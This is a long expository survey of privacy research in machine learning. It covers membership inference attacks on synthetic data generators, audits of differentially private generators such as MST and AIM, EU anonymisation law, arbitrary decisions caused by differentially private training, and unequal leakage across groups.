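Newer generators are often diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a realistic record in many small steps. Their designers have commonly supported privacy claims with distance to the closest record. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to attack these models, which Canada's Vector Institute ran in the winter of 2024–25. The targets had trained on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank, and 71 participants sent in more than 700 entries. The score was the share of members that an attack identified while wrongly flagging 10 percent of non-members, so guessing scores 10 percent.

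| What the attacker had | Best score, single table | Best score, linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and the model | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

If half of the candidates are members, a person flagged by the 25 percent attack was in the data with a probability of 25/35, or 71 percent. For the 46 percent attack, the probability is 82 percent. One team won every track. According to its paper, *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), attacks designed for image models failed on tables, so the team's method instead learned how the model's error on a record varies with the random noise and the step.

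The contest did not compare diffusion models with other generators, so it does not show whether they leak more. Most entrants attacked an early diffusion model, TabDDPM, and the few who also tried the newer TabSyn did worse against TabSyn. TabSyn may be safer, or attackers may only have had less practice with it.

Yao and colleagues ran the winning attack on 20 diffusion models whose outputs had all passed the distance check. For most of the models, the attack, when given access to the model, identified over 20 percent of members with no false alarms. Each test had only 200 non-members, so the true false-alarm rate could still be around 1 percent. Even so, few attacks on synthetic data identify members with such a low rate of false alarms.

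A language model can also generate tables by writing each row as text. *When Tables Leak* (2025) attacks these generators through the strings they memorise from their training rows.

### Adding noise to chosen statistics

The usual remedy is a differentially private generator, and the strongest ones for tables are MST and AIM, which both start from counts. A hospital using MST on a discharge table with 18 columns would first count how many patients have each value in each column. The program then picks 17 pairs of columns that together connect all 18. It favours strongly related pairs, but with some randomness so that the choice reveals little. It counts the combinations in each pair, adds random noise to every count, and produces artificial records that match the noisy counts as closely as possible. AIM adds tables of counts in rounds and can include combinations of three or more columns.

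The guarantee covers the noisy counts, and therefore everything made from them, including a million artificial records. This removes the problem with RAP's large releases. When *A Linear Reconstruction Approach* repeated its attack on a private version of RAP with epsilon at 10, the attack's accuracy on the census data fell by 38.4 points, to the level of random guessing.

The noise added for privacy distorts the counts of small groups most, and members of these groups are also the easiest to recognise. Each patient adds one to a single cell in each of the 35 tables. With epsilon at 1, the allowance δ at 0.01 and equal noise everywhere, every count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 13 patients, even if choosing the pairs uses none of the privacy budget. For a group of 5,000 patients, that is an error of a quarter of one percent. For ten patients with a rare disease, the count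 may well come out as 0 or 23. Combining the tables reduces the error somewhat, while a stricter δ, which a hospital would normally want, increases it.

Software can break the guarantee, as the 2022 experiments showed. In *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited six programs, two each for MST, PrivBayes and a neural generator called DPWGAN. For each experiment they trained 10,000 generators, with and without one record, and used the attacker's errors to calculate the smallest epsilon that could explain the attack's success. An estimate above the promised epsilon proves a violation.

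The audit found violations in five of the six programs, all except the original MST code. Four of the five read the list of categories or the ranges directly from the real data, the fault that the 2022 paper had already reported in PrivBayes. One of these four also reused a fixed random seed, so its noise was the same every time. The fifth, which had passed expert review in a competition run by NIST, had a fault in how it decided when to stop training. The audit also showed the weakness of distance measures, as an attack based on the closest record found violations in only 7 of 24 experiments, while one trained on counts of matching records found them in 16.

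The audit also shows that a failed attack proves little about whether a generator is private. With MST at a promised epsilon of 4, an attacker who saw the model's internals could show a leak equivalent to an epsilon of at least 3.10, but an attacker who saw only the synthetic data could show no leak. This is mildly reassuring for a hospital that publishes only the synthetic data, since today's outsiders seem to learn much less than the guarantee allows.

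Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, went further with a better-built version of the two generators. They used the worst case for privacy, ten identical records plus one that differs in every column, and again trained 10,000 generators. They express the guarantee as a number μ. Telling whether the extra record was present is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, and centres μ apart, produced a single number. With epsilon at 1 and δ at 0.01, the guarantee is μ = 0.45, and the attack showed that the actual value was at least about 0.43. This guarantee limits the attacker's advantage to at most 0.18, and the attack reached about 0.17.

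The guarantee held, but by a very small margin. The test fixed the choice of tables in advance, so it did not check whether the random selection of pairs is also sound.

### Where the trade is worth making

Public bodies have backed synthetic data. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach* quotes NIST's view that it can be "a practical replacement of the original sensitive data", and the Royal Society expressed a similar view. Microsoft and the UN's migration agency released differentially private synthetic records about human trafficking in 2021, and MST and AIM have supported a British release of census data. Without synthetic data, organisations in such cases would probably release either nothing or a de-identified table of real people's records.

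*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) makes the case for synthetic data in health research, using AIM with epsilon = 10 to produce shareable data from surveys and Oura wearables. Its evidence on utility may be good, but its privacy test is limited. The researchers attacked eight records, using a closest-distance method that misses most leaks. The protection depends on the formal guarantee, which is weak at epsilon = 10.

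The argument is much easier to make for uses that do not need accurate statistics. A hospital testing new billing software needs records in the right format, with valid codes and a few awkward cases such as a 400-day stay, but the share of diabetics doesn't have to be right. An engineer can draw such records at random from the published lists of codes without touching patient data, so nothing about any patient can leak. If the software needs more realistic combinations, a private generator with a small epsilon is enough. Someone who later used the same file to study diabetes could get wrong results.

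### What the law counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities, as the Article 29 Working Party, proposed three criteria for judging anonymity: whether someone can single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person from the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that their reconstruction attack shows synthetic data does not meet the first two criteria, at least where the vendor's only protection is a similarity check.

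Membership is not one of the three questions, but learning that someone is in a file amounts to an inference when everyone in it shares a secret, such as missed loan repayments. Yao and colleagues treat the success of membership attacks as an upper limit on the success of more harmful attacks, and want membership attacks to become the standard evidence for any claim of legal anonymity. That would be a strict test, because some data would fail it without any real harm to anyone.

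The EU Court of Justice addressed a related question on 4 September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Board collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some to the consulting firm Deloitte. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the Board had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. The Supervisor found that the Board should have told people about the transfer. A lower court disagreed, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, according to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025).

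The law firm summary *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) lists three holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data is not always personal data for the recipient. The duty to inform people applies when the data is collected, so the Board could not avoid it by pointing out that the recipient had no key. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* adds that whether the recipient holds personal data depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone.

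The case was about coded comments, but its reasoning also fits synthetic data and resembles a threat model. A synthetic hospital file might be anonymous to a software tester but personal data to an insurer that has claims records to compare it with. If the hospital publishes the file online, it has to consider the best-equipped recipient who could plausibly want it. Even if a recipient couldn't identify any patients, the hospital would still have to tell patients who will receive their data when it collects it.

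Regulators issued much of their guidance before the judgment. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, said in December 2024 that an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant, which matters to a vendor who hands over the generator itself. The Board's draft guidelines of January 2025 treated coded data as personal even when someone else holds the key, a position the judgment has since qualified.

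The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published its anonymisation guidance in March 2025. The test in the guidance is whether a "motivated intruder", a competent and determined person without specialist skills, could identify someone. Most of the attacks above require more skill than that, since they involve training hundreds of generators.

### Privacy washing

In the same month, Troncoso and three colleagues brought computer scientists, lawyers and regulators to Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for a seminar on "privacy washing", the use of privacy technology to make a harmful or leaky system look respectable. The seminar's report, *PETs and AI* by De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, records that one panel named synthetic data, differential privacy and federated learning as especially open to misuse, particularly when companies hide implementation details.

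A working group that included Ganev listed ways a privacy technology can be fake. The protection may not match the actual threat, or the vendor may exaggerate it, as with a file declared "truly anonymous" because it passed a distance check. The software may be wrong, as in generators that read their ranges from real data, or the settings may be wrong, such as an epsilon so large that the guarantee is meaningless. The group proposed a "privacy card", a short standard document in which the vendor states the threat model, the technology used and how far it reduces the threat. The group considered a vague claim with no stated adversary enough to call a product fake.

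In her talk, Troncoso argued that collecting less data, or trusting fewer parties, does not necessarily reduce harm, because some harms come from the purpose of the system. A privacy card would not reveal these harms. She concluded that designers should limit what a system is for. A working group she took part in similarly concluded that privacy technology cannot fix a system whose purpose is objectionable. For example, a lender could train its scoring model on perfectly private synthetic records and still use it to find the borrowers most likely to accept a ruinous loan.

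## Arbitrary decisions caused by differentially private training

Differentially private training adds random noise to protect the training records, but that noise also determines some of the model's decisions. A lender can therefore treat some applicants badly even if its purpose is fair and its privacy guarantee is sound. If it trains again on the same records, with the same program and the same epsilon, the new model may be about as accurate as the old one and still reject someone the old one accepted. Equally good models giving different decisions for the same person is called predictive multiplicity. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measures how often it happens.

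The lender cannot remove the noise and keep the privacy guarantee. Without randomness, training on the same records always produces the same model. If Ana's record changed that model even slightly, an attacker who knew the other records could tell whether hers was included.

### Three ways to add the noise

Output perturbation is the simplest. The program trains a model in the ordinary way and then adds normally distributed noise to every weight. The noise needs a standard deviation of

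σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where C is the furthest that one record can move the list of weights. With C = 0.2, δ = 0.00001 and epsilon = 1, σ is about 0.97, and halving epsilon doubles it. Objective perturbation instead adds a random term to the error that training minimises, then solves the altered problem. Both methods suit models like logistic regression, where ordinary training has a single best solution.

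Neural networks usually need DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on models that can decline to answer, sets out the steps:

1. The program draws a random batch, which each record enters with the same small probability.
2. For each record in the batch, it computes the gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would most quickly alter the model's error on that record.
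3. It clips the gradients. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds normal noise in proportion to the clipping limit, divides by the batch size, and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The program repeats this step, often thousands of times, while a separate calculation called an accountant tracks the total privacy loss. Clipping caps what any one person can contribute to a step, so a fixed amount of noise is enough to hide anyone's contribution. Records that the model predicts poorly tend to have long gradients, so clipping shortens theirs the most. Several earlier studies found that private training reduces accuracy more for groups with few records. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, a 2026 theoretical analysis, finds that the noise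 shrinks the progress each step makes on an example, and that some steps make the model worse on it.

### A measure of disagreement

Let p be the probability that a training run produces a model that accepts a particular applicant. The records stay fixed, so only the noise varies. Two separately trained models give her different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Kulynych and colleagues double this so that the scale runs from 0 to 1:

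disagreement = 2 · Pr[f(x) ≠ f′(x)] = 4p(1 − p),

where f and f′ are models from two independent runs. At 0, every run gives her the same answer. At 1, her answer is a fair coin toss.

For a linear model with output perturbation, p has an exact formula. The model accepts an applicant with features x if the score w·x is above zero. Noise changes each weight wⱼ to wⱼ + σzⱼ, where every zⱼ is a separate draw from the standard normal distribution, so the score becomes

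w·x + σ(z₁x₁ + … + z_d x_d).

The sum in brackets is itself normal, with variance x₁² + … + x_d², the square of the L2 length of x. The noisy score therefore has the same distribution as w·x + σ‖x‖z for a single normal draw z. It is positive when z is greater than −w·x / (σ‖x‖), and since the normal distribution is symmetric,

p = Φ( w·x / (σ‖x‖) ),

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard normal distribution below t.

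Suppose σ = 1 and there are two applicants, Dora and Emil. Dora has a noiseless score of 1 and a feature list of length 1, so her ratio is 1 and 84 percent of models accept her. Emil has a noiseless score of 2 and a feature list of length 8, so his ratio is 0.25 and only 60 percent accept him, which makes his decision nearly a coin toss. The disagreement value is 0.53 for Dora and 0.96 for Emil.

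Without noise, logistic regression would give Emil an 88 percent chance of repaying and Dora 73 percent. But Emil's features are more extreme, so they multiply the errors in the weights more. If everyone's feature vector had the same length, the people with the least certain scores would always have the highest disagreement. In real data, someone whom the ordinary model classifies with confidence can also get an arbitrary decision. Halving epsilon would double σ and lower Dora's chance of approval to 69 percent and Emil's to 55 percent.

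### How many times to retrain

Nobody has a comparable formula for DP-SGD or objective perturbation, so Kulynych and colleagues train many models on the same data and count how many accept each person. They prove that 5,000 retrainings are enough to estimate one person's disagreement to within 0.08, with 95 percent probability. The same models can be used for everyone, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. By their bound, estimating disagreement for 1,000 people at once with the same precision takes about 14,400 models.

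This takes little compute for logistic regression on a few hundred records, but much more for neural networks. Compute limited the image experiment to 50 models, for which the bound allows an error of 0.95 on a scale that ends at 1. In a check, the actual errors were much smaller than the bound, but the values for individual images are still rough.

### What the experiments found

The tabular experiments used objective perturbation with epsilon between 0.5 and 2.5, and trained 5,000 models at each setting. The models predicted credit card approval, a couple's use of long-term contraception, breast tumour malignancy, or a skin disease. The datasets are small, with 358 to 1,473 records. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

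| Dataset | AUC, epsilon 0.5 | Mean disagreement, epsilon 0.5 | AUC, epsilon 2.5 | Mean disagreement, epsilon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 52% | 1.00 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Contraception | 58% | 0.90 | 68% | 0.37 |
| Dermatology | 62% | 0.96 | 83% | 0.70 |
| Mammography | 76% | 0.62 | 85% | 0.25 |

Disagreement rose on every dataset with each step towards stronger privacy. Some of these results are less alarming than they look, because no sensible lender would deploy a credit model with an AUC of 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. The credit models also varied in quality, and at epsilon = 0.5 their AUC had a standard deviation of 16 points. Kulynych and colleagues did not discard the less accurate models, because choosing models by their accuracy on private data would itself leak information.

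The image experiment is better evidence for multiplicity in the strict sense. Networks trained with DP-SGD to sort CIFAR-10 images into ten classes averaged 65.4 percent accuracy at epsilon = 2.22, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Mean disagreement was 0.11, but the 95th percentile was 0.81, which corresponds to a split of about 72 to 28 between models. Raising epsilon to 5.59 increased accuracy to 71.1 percent and lowered the 95th percentile of disagreement to 0.59.

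Patients are similarly divided, though the averages don't show it. On the mammography data at epsilon = 2.5, the median disagreement was 0.04, so a typical patient would get the same answer from 99 models in 100. For one patient in 20 it was 0.96 or more, which puts them in Emil's position. For one 56-year-old woman with a malignant tumour, disagreement at epsilon = 2.5 was about 0.55, so roughly 84 percent of models found the tumour. At epsilon = 0.5, only 58 percent did.

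On the contraception data, the arbitrariness of predictions also varied by age, and was higher for people aged 16 to 30 than for those between 30 and 40. The gap narrowed as privacy tightened, but only because disagreement rose towards 1 for everyone.

### Why accuracy does not reveal it

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and every model decides the same 900 correctly and the other 100 at random with even odds. Each model then makes about 950 correct decisions, usually give or take five, so accuracy stays near 95 percent from one training run to the next. But any two models give different decisions for roughly 50 applicants. The second model corrects some of the first one's mistakes and makes about as many new ones, so the total barely changes.

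Checks for fairness between groups can miss arbitrariness for the same reason. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that models can score well on both accuracy and group fairness and still have become more arbitrary. Explaining the decision doesn't help much. If noise has raised the weight on debt, the lender can truthfully tell Emil that his debts counted against him, but he can't know that another training run would have weighed them less. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) draws a distinction he could use, between the decision that the true probabilities would support, given his features, and the one the chosen model made.

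More accurate private training would only partly solve the problem. Kulynych and colleagues tested this on artificial data where ordinary training has one best model. Among private models of equal accuracy, those with stronger privacy could still disagree more. When they allowed accuracy to fall one point below the best, disagreement for some cases rose from 0 to 0.8.

### Ordinary training is random too

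Neural networks start from random weights and are trained on data in random order, so models trained without privacy protection also differ in their predictions. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found that many decisions on standard fairness research datasets are effectively arbitrary. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a related thesis, reports that this is true of 20 percent of decisions by random forests on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants.

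This weakens the claim that privacy introduced the problem, but privacy still makes it worse. Without privacy, logistic regression always gives the same result for a given dataset, so all the disagreement in the tabular experiments came from the noise. For neural networks, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) compared 500 runs of each method and found that test accuracy often varied much more between runs with DP-SGD than with ordinary training.

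Chance also enters through the choice of training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) studies how decisions change when the lender happens to draw a different sample of past customers. Retraining on one fixed dataset doesn't measure this variation. In a simulation in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), 10,000 models trained on the same data behaved alike even where the two classes overlapped. Training each model on fresh data exposed the conflicting cases. Low disagreement in the retraining test therefore doesn't show that a decision is well founded.

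An ordinary model's decision about Emil can change because one stranger's record was or wasn't in the training data. Differentially private training has the advantage of limiting how much that record can change his chances of getting a particular decision, though the decision then depends on the random noise added during training.

### Averaging many models

Training several models and letting them vote makes decisions less arbitrary when the training is not differentially private. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), groups of two, five and ten medical models gave much more stable predictions than single models, though on X-rays the groups still made the mistakes that all their models shared.

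Averaging does not help with output perturbation. If the lender averages k noisy copies of the weights, the noise falls from σ to σ/√k, but the average reveals exactly as much as a single copy with noise σ/√k. To restore the original guarantee, the lender has to start with √k times as much noise. The average then has noise σ again, which puts Dora back at 84 percent and Emil at 60.

Another design keeps the models secret and protects only their answers. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) describes the general scheme. The lender splits the records into separate parts, trains an ordinary model on each, and answers each query with a noisy majority vote. Clear votes cause almost no privacy loss, and the total loss grows with the square root of the number of close votes. The lender can thus answer queries about many applicants like Dora, but the votes on people like Emil are close, and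 the noise may again decide the outcome. According to the review of such systems in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), some versions give no answer when the vote is not decisive.

Refusing to make a decision, or warning that it is unstable, can also leak information about the training data. Kulynych and colleagues left open whether anyone can report disagreement between models privately and still precisely enough to be useful, so their only practical advice is to audit before deployment. If many people get arbitrary decisions at the chosen epsilon, the lender should reconsider using the model. Auditors should not publish all the retrained models, since *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) warns that releasing many near-optimal models can increase the privacy risk.

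### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually does not wrong the person it affects. An algorithm follows rules, so they say its decisions are not arbitrary in the sense of being unconstrained. They think a rejected loan applicant's most plausible complaint is that the lender used a tool that serves the lender's own goals badly. But a lender who wants profit has no duty to anyone to pursue it efficiently, so the applicant has no claim on that ground. They make exceptions for criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate, and for employers who announce criteria that applicants then rely on.

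They argue that an arbitrary rule starts to wrong a person when it shuts them out everywhere, because many companies use one vendor's model or train on the same data. They propose adding randomness so that companies don't all reject the same people. Private training could help because it adds noise. If five lenders each train a private model with separate noise, and each rejects Emil with probability 0.4, the chance that all five reject him is about 1 percent. If all five buy one vendor's private model, they share the same noise and the chance is 40 percent.

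Kulynych and colleagues reply that variety between decision-makers is no benefit in medicine, where a patient wants every hospital to reach the same correct diagnosis. They also reject the idea that the noise makes decisions fair in the way a lottery does, because the noise is added only during training, not drawn again for each decision. Once trained, the model is as fixed as a rule that picks candidates in alphabetical order.

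Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, follow the philosopher John Broome on what makes a lottery fair. He holds that when there isn't enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it, a stronger claim should bring a better chance and a weaker one should still bring some chance. Noisy training gives applicants with weaker claims some chance, but it doesn't always give those with stronger claims a better one. The ordinary model scores Emil higher than Dora, but he has the lower chance under noisy training. A lender that believes in lotteries should hold one openly when it decides, with odds based on the strength of the applicants' claims.

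Arbitrariness that affects some groups more than others may raise a separate legal question. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that models disagreed more about people perceived as female, and argues that such a disparity in hiring is discrimination under Canadian law. That argument doesn't depend on whether a single arbitrary decision is wrong in itself.

A radiologist would also be involved in the 56-year-old's case, but much of this debate treats the model's output as the decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, research on multiplicity rarely tests whether differences between models affect the decisions people make using those models.

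### Setting the noise by attack risk

Fewer people end up in Emil's position when a lender needs less noise. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual way of choosing the noise adds more than the protection requires. Practitioners pick an ε, commonly between 2 and 10, and a tiny δ, find the least noise that satisfies both, and work out what the pair implies about attacks. But a given amount of noise satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and a calculation based on one pair leaves out the rest.

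In the simplest case, the noise is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the most that one record can change the result. At δ = 0.00001, this noise has an ε of about 4.4. Based on that (ε, δ) pair alone, an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members might correctly identify 80 percent of members. The exact figure is 9 percent. An organisation that relied on a single pair to guarantee 9 percent would add about 1.8 times as much noise as it needed.

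Kulynych and colleagues set the amount of noise directly from a limit on attack success, without first choosing epsilon. The user states the limit, for example that an attacker with a 1 percent false positive rate may identify at most 10 percent of training set members, and a program searches for the least noise that meets it. For each amount of noise, the program considers the best possible attack, which compares how likely the released model would be with and without the target's record. The search takes about a minute for a DP-SGD run of 10,000 steps.

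Setting the noise directly from a chosen attack risk cut it by up to half. When GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, was fine-tuned this way to judge the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy was up to 18.3 percentage points higher at the same stated attack risk. The training algorithm is the same, and the less noisy model has a larger epsilon. A lender can therefore use this method to reduce noise only if its regulator limits attack risk rather than fixing epsilon.

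Neither team measured disagreement after recalibrating, but the formula for output perturbation gives a rough estimate. Halving the noise raises Dora's chance of acceptance from 84 to 98 percent and lowers her disagreement to 0.09. Emil's chance rises from 60 to 69 percent, but his disagreement is still 0.85.

A user can instead limit the attacker's advantage. This reduced the noise by up to a factor of 3.5, but it can permit attacks with few false alarms, which are the most dangerous because the attacker can trust their results. With the advantage limited to 0.5, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent might detect members at a rate up to about 30 percentage points higher than under the standard method, though the increase is usually smaller for Gaussian noise. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the false-alarm and detection rates together. They also warn against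 using their method for a badly designed program that occasionally publishes a record outright, where only a tiny δ limits the damage.

A limit on attack advantage also limits the average gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and its accuracy on new ones. One crude attack guesses that everyone the model classifies correctly was in the training data, and its advantage equals that gap. If no attack can have an advantage above 5 percentage points, the average gap cannot exceed 5 points either. In his thesis, Kulynych presents this as a benefit to weigh against arbitrary decisions and calls it the "What You See Is What You Get" property of private training.

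Nobody has settled which attack risk is acceptable. Kulynych and colleagues ask whether the 5 percent threshold common in science would satisfy data protection law, and leave the question to others. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, address the narrower problem of how to state the privacy guarantee. For one image classifier, the usual pair of ε and δ implies that an attacker with a 10 percent false alarm rate could identify up to 99.95 percent of the training set's members, while the true limit is 61 percent. Values of ε can't be compared if their δ differs, and a program with an ε of 8 can be more private in every respect than one with an ε of 6. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting a single number, μ, which Ganev and colleagues used to audit synthetic data generators and which matched the exact guarantee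 of DP-SGD almost perfectly. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) discusses what value to set.

Even an exact privacy guarantee limits only the worst case. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compares language models fine-tuned on the same data to the same ε and δ, where only settings such as those that control the training steps varied. The models differed greatly in how much of their training data they had memorised.

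## Unequal leakage, least-privilege learning and decentralised training

An audit of a trained model usually reports one figure for membership inference, the attacker's advantage averaged over everyone in the data. That average can be close to zero even when people in a small group are much easier to detect. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues worked out when this happens and why it is hard to measure.

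### Why some groups leak more

Their attacker knows the target's record, the population it came from and the training program. The attacker also sees how the trained model performs on the record, for example its loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker may also know which group the target belongs to.

The usual explanation for a successful attack is overfitting, a lower average loss on the training records than on new ones. Overfitting is enough for an attack to work, but some attacks work without it. Suppose a model's loss is exactly 0.3 on every training record, but on new records it is 0 half the time and 0.6 otherwise. The average is 0.3 in both cases, so a standard check shows no overfitting, yet an attacker who guesses "member" only when the loss is 0.3 is always right.

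Kulynych and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. They prove that the best possible attacker's advantage is

V = max over T of | Pr[w ∈ T for members] − Pr[w ∈ T for non-members] |,

where w is whatever the attacker observes and T is any set of values it could take. In the example, T contains only 0.3, the two probabilities are 1 and 0, and V is 1.

The formula also applies within each group when the attacker knows the group. Two groups are equally vulnerable if the distance between members and non-members is the same in both. Small groups tend to have a larger distance, because a model trained on few examples of a group can fit them too closely. On artificial data with a majority of 2,500 records, the difference in vulnerability grew as the minority shrank to 100. The neural networks leaked slightly more about the minority even when the groups were the same size, probably because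 its records were harder to classify.

### Measuring a small group

An auditor has few records from a small group, so chance has a large effect on the result. One common attack method makes this worse by picking the loss threshold that best separates members from non-members in the same data it is tested on. For example, if the losses of one member and one non-member are pure noise, the member has the lower loss half the time, and a threshold between the two separates them perfectly, giving an advantage of 1. Otherwise the best threshold gives an advantage of 0. The average measured advantage is therefore 0.5, even though nothing leaks.

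To expose this bias, Kulynych and colleagues used a training program that returns the same model whatever data it receives. Such a model cannot leak information about the data, but the method still gave an advantage of 4 points for a group of 50 people. Two other attacks did not show the bias. The study's preprint, *Disparate Vulnerability* (Yaghini, Kulynych and colleagues, 2019), used an estimator with a similar fault, and Kulynych and colleagues say in the published version that the preprint's numbers were biased.

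To test real records, the researchers trained 200 models of each kind on random halves of the data and checked whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain. In the Adult census table, only 353 records are in the racial category "Other". The Texas data consists of 50,000 hospital records, and the models predict whether a patient's charges are above the median.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Average advantage, in points | Groups differ |
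|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 84.0% | 0.1 | No |
| Adult | Neural network, 8 units | 84.2% | 0.4 | Yes |
| Adult | Neural network, 32 units | 84.1% | 1.1 | Yes |
| Texas | Logistic regression | 78.3% | 1.4 | No |
| Texas | Neural network, 32 units | 86.4% | 6.6 | Yes |
| Texas | Logistic regression with a fairness constraint | 76.1% | 1.2 | Yes |
| Texas | Private logistic regression, epsilon 10 | 71.1% | 0.5 | No |
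| Texas | Private logistic regression, epsilon 1 | 61.8% | 0.1 | No |

The small network on the Adult data leaked unevenly, even though an advantage of 0.4 points would pass most audits. The leaks were small, and the table doesn't show that any group was in serious danger. The simple attack used here compares a record's loss with the average loss on the training data, so a better attack would probably find more leakage. For a group with only a few hundred members, a "No" in the last column is weak evidence, because the test can easily miss a real difference.

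The fairness constraint in the table requires the model to give each group positive decisions at the same rate. On artificial data, constraints of this kind cut the difference in vulnerability to about a third. On the Texas data, the constraint created a difference between the largest group and three others that was absent with ordinary logistic regression. Such a constraint equalises one quantity an attacker might use, but he can use others. The limit that differential privacy sets on attackers also holds within every group. This limit is very weak at epsilon = 10, but the tests still showed no difference between groups. Differential privacy lowered accuracy by 7 points on the Texas data and by less than one on the Adult data.

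*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) confirms much of this. Models leaked more about minority groups on every dataset it covers, and some fairness methods reduced the risk while others moved it from one group to another. Private training again harmed small groups the most, so it may be worst for the people who most need protection. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) finds that different attacks detect different members, so a group that looks safe to an auditor using one attack may not be safe under another. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz extend the problem to attribute inference, which they call deceptive because an attack that predicts poorly overall can still be a threat.

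Kulynych and colleagues also worried that companies that cannot easily move personal data across borders may trade models instead, and cite low average leakage as evidence that the models do not legally count as personal data.

### Features that reveal only the task

To try to avoid these problems, Ana's phone could turn her photograph into a list of numbers, called features or a representation, and send only that list to a service that detects smiles. Advocates of least-privilege learning hoped that such features would reveal nothing beyond what the task requires. The name comes from a computer security rule that every program should have only the access it needs for its job.

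In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) gave the first formal definition of this goal and proved that it conflicts with usefulness. Their adversary is the service itself, which follows the protocol but uses the features to guess things Ana did not agree to reveal.

The service has to learn the answer to its task, and that answer alone can reveal other information. In a set of face photographs, the label "Attractive" is correlated with the label "Male" (the coefficient is −0.31), so a service that learns only the first can guess the second slightly better. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task, and require only that the features add little to it.

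Let Y be the task's label, Z the features, and S any other attribute. The features satisfy the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every S,

Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] / Pr[correct guess of S from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ.

One measure of their usefulness is

U = log₂( Pr[correct guess of Y from Z] / Pr[correct guess of Y without Z] ).

According to the theorem, if every label is possible for every input, features that satisfy the principle with parameter γ have U of at most γ. This holds however the features are computed, and also when U is replaced by mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

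Suppose 200 people send photographs, 100 with an open mouth and 100 with a closed one. Annotators label 90 of the open-mouthed people and 10 of the others as smiling. The features encode only whether the mouth is open. The service guesses the label correctly half the time without the features and 90 percent of the time with them, an improvement by a factor of 1.8.

Now suppose the service knows that a photograph has the label "smiling" and wants to know which of the 100 people with that label sent it. From the label alone, its chance is 1 in 100. If the features show an open mouth, 90 candidates remain, and if they show a closed mouth, 10 remain. Its overall chance is

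0.9 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.02.

The features double the chance of identifying the sender, a larger gain than the factor of 1.8 on the task. If the annotators had always based the label on whether the mouth was open, all 100 people labelled "smiling" would have open mouths, and the features would give no information beyond the label.

The proof uses the same reasoning. When every label is possible for every input, learning the label Y rules out no input, so it does not reduce the worst-case leakage from Z about the input. Because Y depends on the input, that leakage is at least as large as the leakage about Y, which is at least U.

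The assumption about labels is realistic for subjective tasks such as judging expressions, where annotators disagree. It fails when the input fully determines the label. Perfect least privilege is then possible because the phone can compute the label itself and send only that. But a phone that can compute the label no longer needs the service.

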